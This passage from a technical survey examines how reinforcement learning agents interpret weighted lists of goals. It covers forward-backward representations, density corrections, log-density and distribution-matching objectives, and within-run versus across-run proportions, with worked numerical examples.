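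The levers with "wait" show the difference. In a small environment, an exact representation can use one number per state. Let $B(s)$ have $1/\rho(s)$ in the position for $s$ and zeros elsewhere. Then $z_r$ is simply the reward function, and $F(s,a,z)$ lists the discounted time in each state under the best policy for the reward $z$. For the 50/50 list at $\gamma = 0.9$, multiplying $F$ by $1-\gamma$ gives these occupancies:

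| Action | A, under the policy for A | B, under the policy for B | Averaged value | A and B, under the policy for the list | Forward-backward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a | 0.72 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.72 and 0 | 0.36 |
| Pull b | 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0 and 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Pull c | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Wait | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.405 and 0.405 | 0.405 |

Only the last row differs. Under the policy for the list, an agent that waited would pull lever c afterwards, so waiting is worth 0.405 and the agent pulls lever c at once.

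The agent learns $F$ and $B$ from recorded transitions, without any rewards. Each training step takes a transition, an unrelated recorded state $s'$ and a random task vector $z$. It adjusts both functions so that the predicted time in $s'$ matches any time spent there now plus the discounted prediction from one step later under $\pi_z$. The agent can reuse the same transition with any number of task vectors. Since $\pi_z$ is defined through $F$, the policies change as the predictions improve.

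### How training errors affect the policy

A real network satisfies the second condition only approximately. Suppose that for the task vector $z_r$, and from every starting state and action, the errors in predicted discounted time add up to at most $\varepsilon$ over all states. Touati and Ollivier prove that the value of $\pi_{z_r}$ is then within

$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\,\max_s |r(s)|}{1-\gamma}$$

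of the optimum. For a 70/30 list at $\gamma = 0.9$, errors that amount to 1% of the agent's discounted time allow a shortfall of up to 0.21 in the score. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same 1% allows a shortfall of 2.1, which is no guarantee at all, since scores can't exceed one. A sharper version of the result shows that the errors that matter are those within one step of the optimal path.

When a list's task vector is unlike those in training, the agent can evaluate a set of familiar policies as a safeguard. The formula $F(s,a,z)^\top z_r$ gives the value of any policy $\pi_z$ on the new reward, so the agent can take the action with the highest value under any of them. This is generalized policy improvement again, with policies from the learned family in place of stored ones. Touati and Ollivier mention this option but didn't need it in their experiments.

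### Why an averaged goal isn't enough

Feeding an ordinary goal-conditioned network the average of the goals does not reliably make it pursue the whole weighting. In the corridor, the ends are at −2 and 2, so their average is 0. The network treats this as an ordinary goal, and the agent, which starts at 0, stays there. If each goal instead has its own input, switched on for that goal and off for the rest, the network never received the average in training, so its output depends on how it extrapolates.

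A better encoding of single goals doesn't fix this. In an example from Touati and Ollivier, an agent on a ring can step either way or stay put. Let $B(g)$ be an arrow from the centre of the ring to $g$, and let $F$ be the arrow to the agent's next position. Their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the agent steps towards $g$. The agent can therefore reach any single goal optimally with an encoding of only two numbers, however large the ring.

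Suppose the ring is a clock face with twelve positions, and the agent's list puts half the weight on two o'clock and half on ten o'clock. The average of the two arrows points to twelve o'clock. An agent that starts there never leaves and scores 0, while going to either goal would score 0.405. With goals at three and nine o'clock, the arrows cancel and the agent has no preference.

The arrows fail because they satisfy only the first condition. Their product shows which way to go, but it doesn't equal the time the agent will spend in the goal, and the proof requires that time to be correct for every policy in the family. An encoding can work perfectly for single goals and still contain no information about how to trade one goal off against another.

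### Correcting for the training data

The factor $\rho$ in the task vector is easy to overlook. For a single goal it makes no difference, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. The agent can simply use $B(g)$ as its task vector, as Touati and Ollivier do. But someone who then draws goals from $w$ and averages their encodings gets

$$\sum_g w_g\, B(g) = \sum_g \rho(g)\,\frac{w_g}{\rho(g)}\,B(g),$$

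which is the task vector for a reward of $w_g/\rho(g)$. The agent optimizes the weights divided by the density of the training data, so it overvalues goals it rarely visited in training. The correct vector is

$$z_w = \sum_g w_g\,\rho(g)\,B(g).$$

Suppose 60% of the robot's training data comes from the hall, 10% from the kitchen and the rest from the dock. A user asks for 70% hall and 30% kitchen.

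| Task vector | Effective reward, hall | Effective reward, kitchen | Rescaled to sum to one | Robot's choice | Score on the user's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 B(hall) + 0.3 B(kitchen) | 1.17 | 3.00 | 28% and 72% | Walk to the kitchen | 0.306 |
| 0.42 B(hall) + 0.03 B(kitchen) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% and 30% | Stop in the hall | 0.630 |

The uncorrected vector reverses the user's priorities, even though the representation is perfect. Even with equal weights, if one of two goals is ten times rarer in the data, the agent treats it as ten times more valuable and will walk up to 21 extra steps to reach it at $\gamma = 0.9$. Touati and Ollivier do add plain encodings in some experiments. When they subtract encodings of forbidden states, they include an adjustable constant that partly makes up for the unknown densities.

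If the training data is still available, there is no need to estimate $\rho$. One can label each recorded state with its weight on the list, or zero if it isn't listed, and average the weight times $B$ over the data. This average already includes the density, and it also works when a goal is a region of a continuous space. But a small sample can miss a rare goal. If the kitchen makes up one record in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no kitchen, and the agent then gives it no reward.

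The sample also has to come from the training distribution. If the agent observes rewards while following some other policy, the plain average has the wrong densities. Touati and Ollivier correct for this with

$$z = C_{\text{train}}\, C_{\text{test}}^{-1}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[r(s)B(s)\big],$$

where each $C$ is the average of $BB^\top$ under the corresponding distribution. The correction is exact when the reward is a weighted sum of the entries of $B$.

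Papers define $B$ differently. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (Stojanovic and Proutiere, 2026) leaves $\rho$ out of the factorization, so that $M = F^\top B$. Under that convention, the plain sum $\sum_g w_g B(g)$ is correct, and an average over the data has to divide by $\rho$. In practice, the paper drops the division. By its own formula, this multiplies each reward by the density, which would turn the 70/30 list into roughly 93/7. Anyone giving such an agent carefully chosen weights needs to check which convention its code follows.

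### What a short vector leaves out

In a finite environment, an exact representation exists if $d$ is at least the number of states times the number of actions. Practical agents use a much smaller $d$, so some reward functions have to share a task vector. If $B$ is fixed and $F$ is otherwise perfect, the agent acts optimally for the weighted sum of the entries of $B$ that best approximates the reward. It ignores any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with $B$.

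For example, suppose $B$ doesn't distinguish the hall from the kitchen. With the same training data as before, the best approximation to the 70/30 list gives both rooms a reward of 0.64, the average of 0.7 and 0.3 weighted by the data. The robot is indifferent between stopping in the hall and walking on to the kitchen, and breaking the tie the wrong way halves its score.

Touati and Ollivier expect a small $d$ to generally preserve the broad layout of a reward but blur its details. In a maze with four rooms, an agent with $d = 25$ often stopped next to its goal, while value maps for $d = 75$ were much sharper. The blurring might matter little for a nearby goal, but it could matter more for a list that gives neighbouring places very different weights. Around 100 dimensions were enough for navigation in a version of Ms. Pac-Man where the agent received only screen images and had 148 possible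 goals. At its best dimension, the method matched goal-conditioned baselines on single goals.

The same agents could follow instructions that a trained goal-conditioned agent can't take as input, such as reaching a goal while avoiding forbidden places, or passing up a small reward nearby for a larger one further away. The evidence for these tasks is example trajectories, not success rates.

### Which rewards to prepare for

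When a task vector can't hold everything about the reward, *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) chooses what to keep by maximizing average performance under a prior, a probability distribution over the rewards the agent might receive. If several rewards share a task vector, the best policy for that vector is the one that is optimal for their average, weighted by how likely each is. The agent can't tell from the vector which of these rewards it has been given, so it treats their weighted mixture as its task.

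Under a prior that contains only single goals, the vector only needs to identify the goal. In a finite environment, one number is enough, since the agent can assign a different number to each state. Ollivier notes that this fails once the prior includes other rewards. With goals numbered 1 to 100, an equal weighting of goals 20 and 60 would average to 40, the same code as goal 40.

One of the proposed priors contains weighted lists of goals. It draws a number of goals from the training data, gives each a random positive or negative weight $w_i$, and sets the reward at each goal to $w_i/\rho(g_i)$, up to a common scale. It divides by $\rho$ because otherwise every value would be zero in a continuous space. The division also makes the plain sum of encodings the right task vector for this reward. But the weights then no longer multiply shares of time, so a user who wants the mixture reading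 still has to include the correction.

A prior of dense random rewards can lead to narrow features. Suppose the agent can reach any state and stay there, the discount factor is close to one, and the task vector has only one number. For any Gaussian prior, the best feature is then nonzero at just two states. The agent goes to whichever of the two has the higher reward, so it ignores a list whose goals are all at other states. Ollivier suggests mixing dense priors with goal-based ones but says it is unclear how much this would help. The paper gives algorithms for training with such mixtures but no experiments.

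By this standard, there is no particular reason to expect forward-backward representations to be optimal, because they are trained to predict where many policies lead without a stated distribution of tasks. That may be reasonable for an agent whose users could ask for anything, but an agent that will mostly receive lists of three or four goals could probably do better by training on such lists.

### Goal-reaching tests and general rewards

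In the taxonomy of Di Ventura and colleagues, goal-conditioned agents can accept no more tasks than there are states. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) compares a strong goal-conditioned method with several agents that accept general rewards, using datasets of 100,000 transitions. On two locomotion tasks without a natural goal state, the goal-conditioned agent received the state with the highest known reward as its goal. It did well in the two goal-reaching domains but worse than every general-reward method at locomotion, presumably because a single high-reward posture describes walking poorly.

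The forward-backward agent reached about 80% of the performance of an agent trained separately on each task. Its main weakness was that it overestimated the value of actions missing from the data. When Jeen removed every leftward move from a maze dataset, the agent reached neither of two goals. A variant that lowers the predicted value of missing actions reached both. Overall, two variants of this kind scored 137% and 150% of the original agent's performance.

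Stojanovic and Proutiere tested both kinds of task with a simulated four-legged robot that has to learn to walk as well as find its way through a maze. Their method, FBπ-Switch, adds a second policy that chooses subgoals. To evaluate a subgoal $w$, the agent needs to know what happens if it follows the policy for $w$ until it arrives and then switches to some policy $\pi$. They prove a formula for the successor measure of this plan. Write $d_x^{\pi}(y)$ for the occupancy of $y$ when the agent starts in $x$ and follows $\pi$. In these terms, the plan's occupancy of any state $y$ is

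$$d_s^{\pi_w}(y) + \eta\,\big[d_w^{\pi}(y) - d_w^{\pi_w}(y)\big], \qquad \eta = \frac{d_s^{\pi_w}(w)}{d_w^{\pi_w}(w)}.$$

The factor $\eta$ is the expected discount at first arrival in $w$. The bracket replaces $\pi_w$'s occupancy from then on with $\pi$'s. In the example of the robot at the dock, the subgoal is the hall and $\pi$ walks to the kitchen. The policy for the hall has occupancies of 0.90 in the hall and 0 in the kitchen, and $\eta = 0.9$. The switching plan therefore has occupancies of $0.9 + 0.9(0.1 - 1) = 0.09$ in the hall and $0 + 0.9(0.9 - 0) = 0.81$ in the kitchen, the same as walking straight through. An agent can use predictions it already has to score a detour on the whole list.

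The table gives success rates for single goals. HIQL is a goal-conditioned method that also uses subgoals.

| Maze | HIQL | Forward-backward | FBπ-Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 93% | 47% | 87% |
| Large | 73% | 21% | 66% |
| Giant | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| Teleport | 42% | 25% | 40% |

An agent that accepts any reward can thus come close to a specialist on the specialist's own task, although the plain forward-backward agent was far behind. Much of HIQL's lead came from its subgoals. Without subgoals, HIQL succeeded 23% of the time in the large maze and FBπ-Switch 37%.

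Stojanovic and Proutiere then put rewards in several regions of the large and giant mazes, so that the robot had to weigh nearby rewards against distant ones. Of these tests, this is the closest to a weighted list of goals. FBπ-Switch had the best average return over five tasks, using the same models as before. In the giant maze, the version without subgoals also did well, probably because strong rewards nearby were enough to guide it. The subgoal policy in these experiments was an approximation. It omitted the part of the formula that subtracts the rewards $\pi_w$ would have collected after arriving, because the networks had trouble learning that part.

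All of these agents act in the environment they trained in. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave agents a grid of 81 cells with a random reward in each, in effect a weighted list covering the whole grid. Agents pretrained without rewards adapted to new lists as long as the layout stayed fixed. When the training data mixed several layouts, their performance collapsed, because a policy that can't identify the current layout chooses actions suited to an average of them. Adding a learned estimate of the layout to the agents' input restored much of their ability to adapt.

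The effect was milder in a simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded movements. Training under varied wind and gravity raised its tracking error under familiar conditions from 117 to 133, and an estimate of the conditions lowered it to 122. Grigsby and colleagues point out that such agents depend on training data that covers states and actions widely, and perform poorly when they have to collect the data themselves.

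### Any reward as a single goal

The ICLR Blogposts conversion instead keeps the task to a single goal, the added success state, and changes the environment to fit the reward. For rewards between zero and one, the new transition probabilities from an ordinary state $s$ are

$$P_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} \gamma\,P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } s' \text{ is an ordinary state,} \\ (1-\gamma)\,r(s,a) & \text{if } s' \text{ is the success state,} \\ (1-\gamma)\,(1-r(s,a)) & \text{if } s' \text{ is the failure state.} \end{cases}$$

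A run is still going after $t$ steps with probability $\gamma^t$, and then ends in success on the next step with probability $(1-\gamma)r$. Adding this up over all steps gives

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

which is the normalized value under the original reward. For the 70/30 list, the robot ends in success with probability 0.630 if it stops in the hall and 0.306 if it walks to the kitchen. These are its scores under the mixture reading.

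The equivalence holds only if the goal-reaching agent doesn't discount the success state. Let $\gamma'$ be its own discount factor and $J_{\gamma}$ the normalized value at discount factor $\gamma$. The theorem in full is that the discounted occupancy of the success state equals

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma'}{1-\gamma\gamma'}\;J_{\gamma\gamma'}(\pi).$$

With $\gamma' = 1$, this is $J_\gamma$. With any smaller value, the agent optimizes the original reward at the lower discount factor $\gamma\gamma'$, which can change the best policy. Suppose a goal with weight 0.3 is one step away and a goal with weight 0.7 is six steps away on a separate path. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the far goal is better (0.37 versus 0.27). An agent that also uses $\gamma' = 0.9$ effectively discounts at 0.81 and picks the near goal (0.24 versus 0.20).

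The Cliff Walking test shows why the conversion is hard to learn from. The original rewards are 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere and −100 on the cliff. Rescaled to between zero and one, they become 1, 0.99 and 0. A run that ends in an ordinary square, however far from the goal, then counts as a success 99% of the time. The agent has to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 100% one when each outcome is recorded only as success or failure. Ordinary Q-learning instead receives the rewards themselves at every step.

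With 100,000 recorded transitions each, all four goal-reaching methods did worse than Q-learning. Hindsight relabelling barely helped, probably because it uses ordinary states as practice goals, and the success state isn't an ordinary state.

The conversion did better in the second test, River Swim. The agent must keep swimming right against random currents to reach a reward of 1, while moving left earns a distracting 0.005. On short rivers, Q-learning on the original problem learned faster and scored higher than a goal-conditioned version on the converted one. On longer rivers, the goal-conditioned version did as well or better, perhaps because the conversion made it explore more effectively. The ICLR Blogposts article concludes that its experiments don't yet support using goal-reaching methods for general rewards.

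The claim that maximizing a reward is equivalent to reaching a goal is therefore true if one may build a new environment for each reward. It doesn't apply to an agent whose goals are the states of the environment it trained in. With the three levers, no goal makes such an agent pull lever c, the best action for the 50/50 list. Even if its goal is the dead end, it pulls a or b, since lever c never leads there. An agent whose goal is the success state does pull lever c, but only after training in an environment built for that list.

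## Whether weights set priorities or proportions

A user who asks for 70% hall and 30% kitchen may mean that the hall matters more, or that the robot should spend 70% of its time there. An agent that maximizes weighted occupancy treats the numbers as priorities, and a lower-priority goal may get no time. To get proportions, the agent has to sample goals from the distribution or maximize something else.

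### Thresholds

Under the mixture reading, mixing policies only averages their scores, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, so as the weights change, the best one stays best until another scores higher, and then the behaviour changes all at once.

With the three levers, the agent pulls c while A's weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, and pulls a or b outside that range. Its behavior is therefore the same at 40/60 and 60/40 but changes between 62/38 and 63/37. If A and B are absorbing goals, each reachable with certainty in one step, the only threshold is at 0.5, so the agent goes to A every time whether the weights are 51/49, 70/30 or 99/1.

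A committed agent has no thresholds, because its weights are the odds of the draw.

| Weights, A/B | Levers, mixture reading | Levers, committed reading | Equally near goals, mixture reading | Equally near goals, committed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | a | a in 90% of runs, b in 10% | Always A | A in 90% of runs |
| 70/30 | a | a in 70%, b in 30% | Always A | A in 70% |
| 60/40 | c | a in 60%, b in 40% | Always A | A in 60% |
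| 50/50 | c | a in 50%, b in 50% | Any mix of A and B | A in 50% |
| 30/70 | b | a in 30%, b in 70% | Always B | A in 30% |

The table can also be used to test how an agent interprets its weights when nobody has documented it. Changing the weights from 90/10 to 70/30 doesn't change a mixture agent's behavior, but it makes a committed agent go to B more often. The test takes repeated runs, but not many, because at 70/30 a committed agent has only a 3% chance of going to A ten times in a row. If the goals are equally near, 50/50 is a poor choice for the test because a mixture agent may break the tie at random and look committed.

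A trained agent may treat its weights as neither priorities nor proportions. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, warn that an agent can ignore its weights and still do well on the usual metrics. One of these, expected utility, scores each weighting using the best policy the agent produced under any weights. An agent that goes to B when A has more weight, and to A when B does, therefore gets full marks. Scoring the policy the agent actually used is better but still lenient. An agent that always pulls lever c, whatever the weights, averages 0.45 over all possible weightings, which is 82% of a perfect agent's score.

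They propose running the agent under many weightings and computing, for each objective, the rank correlation between its weight and its return. This test exposes both of these agents, but it doesn't distinguish the two readings, because with two goals, raising A's weight never reduces the time spent in A under either reading. With three goals, the test can penalize a perfect mixture agent. If the goals are equally near and absorbing, weights of 40/35/25 send the agent to the first goal and weights of 45/55/0 send it to the second, so the first goal's occupancy falls to zero even though its weight rises.

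### Maximizing the log of the density

Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, train a policy that takes a whole goal distribution as its input, which sounds like exactly what a user with a weighted list needs. The input is a vector of parameters $\omega$ that describes a probability density $p_\omega$ over states. But the agent maximizes the logarithm of that density:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log p_\omega(s_t)\Big].$$

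They argue for this objective because it is general. Take any reward function $r(s)$ and define $p(s) = e^{r(s)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the density integrate to one. Then $\log p(s) = r(s) - \log Z$, and subtracting the same constant at every step doesn't change which policy is best. Every reward that depends only on the state is therefore the log of some goal distribution, up to a constant. $Z$ must be finite for this to work. The length of a run also must not depend on what the agent does, or the constant would reward finishing early or late. A particular family of densities covers only some rewards, so the choice of family determines which tasks the agent can accept.

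The argument is correct, but it concerns what the input can express. It does not justify taking the logarithm of numbers that a user meant as multipliers of time, and doing so can reverse a ranking. Suppose three places have densities of 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02.

| Policy | Average density | Average log density |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Half the time at 0.68, half at 0.02 | 0.35 | −2.15 |

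The second policy is better under the mixture reading but much worse under the log objective, because the logarithm heavily penalizes time in unlikely places. The penalty is infinite where the density is zero, so if only the listed goals have positive density, every policy scores minus infinity when the agent starts anywhere else. Someone has to assign a small density to the unlisted states, and that choice can change which policy is best. If the dead end in the lever example has a density of 0.01 and A and B share the rest, lever a overtakes lever c under the log objective only when A's density exceeds 0.85, compared with about 0.62 under the mixture reading. If the dead end's density is 0.001, the log objective's threshold rises to 0.94.

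The log objective is still linear in occupancy, so it doesn't make the agent visit goals in proportion to their density either. If several absorbing goals are equally near, the agent always goes to the one with the highest density. Nasiriany and colleagues say explicitly that they maximize likelihood and don't try to match the distribution.

Their densities come from three families. The simplest is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, for which the reward is

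$$r(s) = -\tfrac12 (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

after dropping constants. A large variance tells the agent to ignore part of the state, and a correlation can express "put the item near the box, wherever the box is", which no single goal state can. The second family is a mixture of four Gaussians, each with its own weight. The third is a Gaussian in the compressed space of a neural network that has learned to encode states, which makes it usable with images.

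The mixture of Gaussians is the closest to a weighted list, but its weights affect the reward surprisingly little. If two well-separated Gaussians of equal width have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the rewards at their centres differ by $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. An agent loses the same amount by standing 1.3 standard deviations from a centre.

During training, the policy and the value function both receive $\omega$ alongside the state. The agent stores each run it collects under a distribution. It later relabels some of the data, replacing the mean with a state reached later in the run and the covariance with one drawn from those already stored. The agent learned more slowly without this hindsight relabelling of distributions, especially when the mean was not relabelled.

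A user can fit $\omega$ as a density to example states in which the task is complete, instead of writing it by hand. Thirty to fifty examples are enough. For a long task, the user can fit a joint Gaussian to pairs of states, where the first shows a subtask complete and the second shows the final arrangement. Conditioning the Gaussian on a new final arrangement then gives a goal distribution for the subtask.

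The experiments used three simulated settings: a flat world with movable objects, a robot arm with a box and four blocks, and a furniture kit with three shelves and a pole. The agent using distributions fitted to examples often did as well as one that received the true reward. It consistently beat VICE, which trains a classifier on the same examples. VICE often failed to learn, perhaps because it had far fewer examples than the hundreds or thousands its developers had used. On the long tasks, the agent handled arrangements it hadn't seen in training and completed far more subtasks than either VICE or a goal-conditioned agent that aimed directly for the final state. The comparison with the goal-conditioned agent is somewhat uneven, since that agent had no help in splitting up the task.

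None of this tests whether the agent follows the weights. In the only task with several separate goals, the agent had to move an object to any one of four locations, so an agent that always picked the same location would have passed.

### Matching the weights

To make occupancy follow the weights, one can minimize the divergence between them. Write $H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\log d(s)$ for the entropy of the occupancies. Then

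$$\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,w) = \sum_s d(s)\log\frac{d(s)}{w(s)} = -\Big[\sum_s d(s)\log w(s) + H(d)\Big].$$

Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the expected log weight plus the entropy of the occupancies. The first term is the log objective again, up to a constant factor. The entropy term produces proportions, because it gives diminishing returns to time spent in any one place.

For two equally near absorbing goals, the time outside the goals is the same under every policy, so only the share $x$ of goal time in A matters. If A's weight is $w$, the objective is

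$$x\log w + (1-x)\log(1-w) - x\log x - (1-x)\log(1-x),$$

and its derivative, $\log\frac{w}{1-w} - \log\frac{x}{1-x}$, is zero at $x = w$. A 70/30 list now produces a 70/30 split. When the list has a single goal, the distinction between matching and maximizing mostly disappears, and *f-Policy Gradients* (2023) trains goal-conditioned agents by matching their visits to a target with all its weight on the goal.

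*Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) uses this objective to teach agents to explore. The reward, $\log w(s) - \log d(s)$, is difficult to work with because it depends on the policy's own occupancy. The algorithm therefore alternates between fitting a density model to the states that all earlier policies visited and training a new policy on $\log w(s)$ minus the log of that density, which sends the agent to states it has visited too rarely. Each new policy solves an ordinary problem with a fixed reward, so it may go straight to the most under-visited state. Only the average over all the policies matches the target. To act, the agent draws one of the stored policies at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, much like a committed agent.

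Averaging over past policies matters in practice. The agent in a small grid kept alternating between the left and right halves when it did not average. In a simulated robot's workspace, an agent that used averaging learned to spread its visits over the space, and later found hidden goals in a quarter of the episodes that the next best method needed.

The forward-backward agents of Touati and Ollivier are unreliable for matching because their policies may all be deterministic. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) give the simplest counterexample in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, an environment with one state and two actions. The task is to use both actions equally often. Every ordinary reward has a best policy that always takes the same action, so the agent may never find the even split.

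Bagatella and colleagues' version adds an entropy bonus during training, so that behaviour is nearly random for task vectors near the origin and nearly deterministic for those near the edge of a ball. They prove that, with exact training, the resulting family of policies contains one arbitrarily close to the best for any differentiable function of occupancy. The theorem doesn't identify that policy, so the agent has to search for it by trying task vectors and predicting the occupancy each would produce. The search produces a single policy rather than a collection to draw from.

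A user can't skip the search by passing the weights in as rewards. In the two-action environment with $\alpha = 1$, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 produce a 60/40 split. Using $\log 0.7$ and $\log 0.3$ instead produces 70/30, but this works because there is only one state. In longer tasks, an entropy bonus on actions doesn't spread out where the agent ends up.

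### Covering goals without a target

Matching requires a target distribution in advance. A chemist looking for stable molecules doesn't have one, because a structure reveals itself as a goal only when the agent reaches it. For this case, *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* maximizes

$$\sum_{g} \Big(d(g) - \tfrac12 d(g)^2\Big)$$

over all the goal states. The first term is total time in the goals and the second is a penalty for concentrating it. An extra moment in goal $g$ is worth $1 - d(g)$, so it always counts for something but counts for less in a goal the agent already visits often. Time outside the goals earns nothing, whereas an objective that rewards entropy everywhere can pay the agent to visit useless states.

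The algorithm builds a collection of policies one at a time. After an initial exploration phase, each round has four steps:

1. Run the current collection, drawing one policy per episode, and estimate $d(g)$ for the goals it reaches.
2. Set the reward to $1 - d(g)$ in each of those goals and zero elsewhere.
3. Train a new policy for this reward on all the data so far.
4. Add it to the collection in round $k$ with probability $2/(k+1)$, and shrink the other probabilities to make room.

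Suppose two absorbing goals, A and B, are equally near. If the first policy goes to A, the second goes to B, the third to A, and so on. The probability of drawing a policy that goes to A is 100% after the first round, then 33%, 67%, 40% and 60% after the next four, and it approaches one half.

With exact learning, the score after $K$ rounds is within $2/(K+1)$ of the best possible. The full theorem adds terms for limited data, for cutting runs short and for value functions that the network can't represent. It also makes the strong assumption that the data covers every state and action that any policy would often use, which is why the method has an exploration phase.

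In a seven-state environment with three goals, the method spent equal time at each goal and kept a high return. Q-learning with an exploration bonus found one good path and kept following it. State marginal matching spent time in non-goal states, partly because its target density, proportional to $e^{r(s)}$, assigns a third of the probability to the four states that aren't goals. In four simulated robot tasks with several goal regions, the method matched the best competitor's return and also had high diversity, though one of the two diversity measures was the penalty in the method's own objective.

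This objective treats all goals alike, so it can't express a 70/30 split between two goals, and even equal treatment doesn't give equal visits. Suppose one goal is two steps away and another is ten, on separate paths, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The best mix goes to the near goal in 75% of runs, which gives the near goal an occupancy of 0.61 and the far one 0.09. A more equal split would lose more in total goal time than it gained in diversity.

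### Within an episode or across episodes

A robot that spends 70% of its days entirely in the hall and the rest entirely in the kitchen has the same average occupancy as one that splits every day 70/30 between them. Objectives that depend only on expected occupancy score the two robots equally, but the difference may matter a great deal to the user. If the goals are absorbing, the robot can't leave a goal once it reaches it, so only the first kind of split is possible.

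For a weighted sum, the expected score of one run equals the score of the average run. For objectives with diminishing returns, the two can differ. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) prove this in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, using a start state, two absorbing states and a cost equal to the sum of squared occupancies. At $\gamma = 0.9$, choosing between the absorbing states with equal probability gives a cost of 0.415 when computed from the average occupancies. Any single run ends in one absorbing state and has a cost of 0.82, whatever the policy. The expected excess over 0.415 is therefore 0.405 for one run, and a tenth of that when the occupancies of ten runs are averaged before squaring. An agent that will run only once gains nothing here from randomizing.

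An agent that can move between goals can get the proportions right within each run, but it needs memory. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which an agent had to split 12 steps between two states in the ratio 1:2. The best policy for a single run used its history and matched the target every time. The best policy for the average over runs had no memory and sometimes missed. If an agent could freely pick either state at each step, and picked at random with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, it would spend exactly four steps in the first and eight in the second in only 24% of runs.

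Using memory is computationally demanding, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) instead looks for approximately optimal behaviour by planning while the agent acts. It focuses on single runs because people often judge a policy by just one run.

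Discounting can also make the weights differ from the proportions of clock time. Suppose a robot starts in room A, can move to room B at any step, and has to match weights of 70% for A and 30% for B at $\gamma = 0.9$. It can stay in A for 11 steps and then in B forever, because those first 11 steps make up 69% of its discounted time. Anyone watching would think it had the weights backwards, since it spends far more steps in B. A user who wants proportions of clock time should ask for shares of the steps in a run of fixed length.

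### Giving weights to a pretrained agent

Most agents that accept weights maximize a weighted sum, so a 70/30 weighting will usually act as a priority, though a weak one because distance can override it. With deterministic moves and absorbing goals, each step of distance multiplies a goal's value by $\gamma$, so a heavier weight offsets a fixed number of extra steps. The table shows how much further away the heavier of two goals can be before the agent chooses the lighter one.

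| Weights | Extra steps at γ = 0.9 | Extra steps at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 3 | 40 |
| 70/30 | 8 | 84 |
| 90/10 | 20 | 218 |
| 99/1 | 43 | 457 |

The discount factor is usually fixed during training, so a user may not know which column applies. de las Heras Molins and colleagues note that linear weights can't enforce a strict order of priority. One reason, shown in the table, is that a long enough detour outweighs any set of weights.

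If the user knows the distances, dividing each weight by $\gamma^k$, where $k$ is the goal's distance from the start, cancels the effect of discounting. Suppose a goal with weight 0.7 is ten steps away and one with weight 0.3 is one step away, on separate paths. At $\gamma = 0.9$ their discounted values are 0.24 and 0.27, so the agent picks the near one. After the correction the rewards are 2.01 and 0.33, and it picks the far one. The correction works only for that starting point. It also gives the higher-weighted goal priority at any distance, so the agent would choose a goal with weight 0.51 a thousand steps away over one with weight 0.49 one step away.

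Sampling a goal avoids the override but still distorts the proportions. In the same example, a committed agent sets out for the far goal in 70% of runs but spends more discounted time in the near one (0.27 versus 0.24) because it arrives much sooner. To split its discounted goal time 70/30 in favor of the far goal, it would have to sample that goal 86% of the time.

Adding another kind of reward, such as a penalty for energy use, can also distort the priorities if its scale differs, as it did for the simulated rabbit. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) sets priorities by limiting how much each objective can influence a policy update, instead of weighting rewards.

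Finally, an agent may respond well only to weights close to those it trained with. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) let agents collect experience under one reward, then recomputed the rewards for that experience under other parameters, which the agents received as input. Changing the parameters after training made simulated bodies run at different speeds, stand at different heights or move more efficiently. Average performance on these alternative objectives was 0.58, against 0.26 for an agent trained on the original reward alone. Performance declined as the requested objective moved further from the original, because the agent had seen less of the behaviour it needed.
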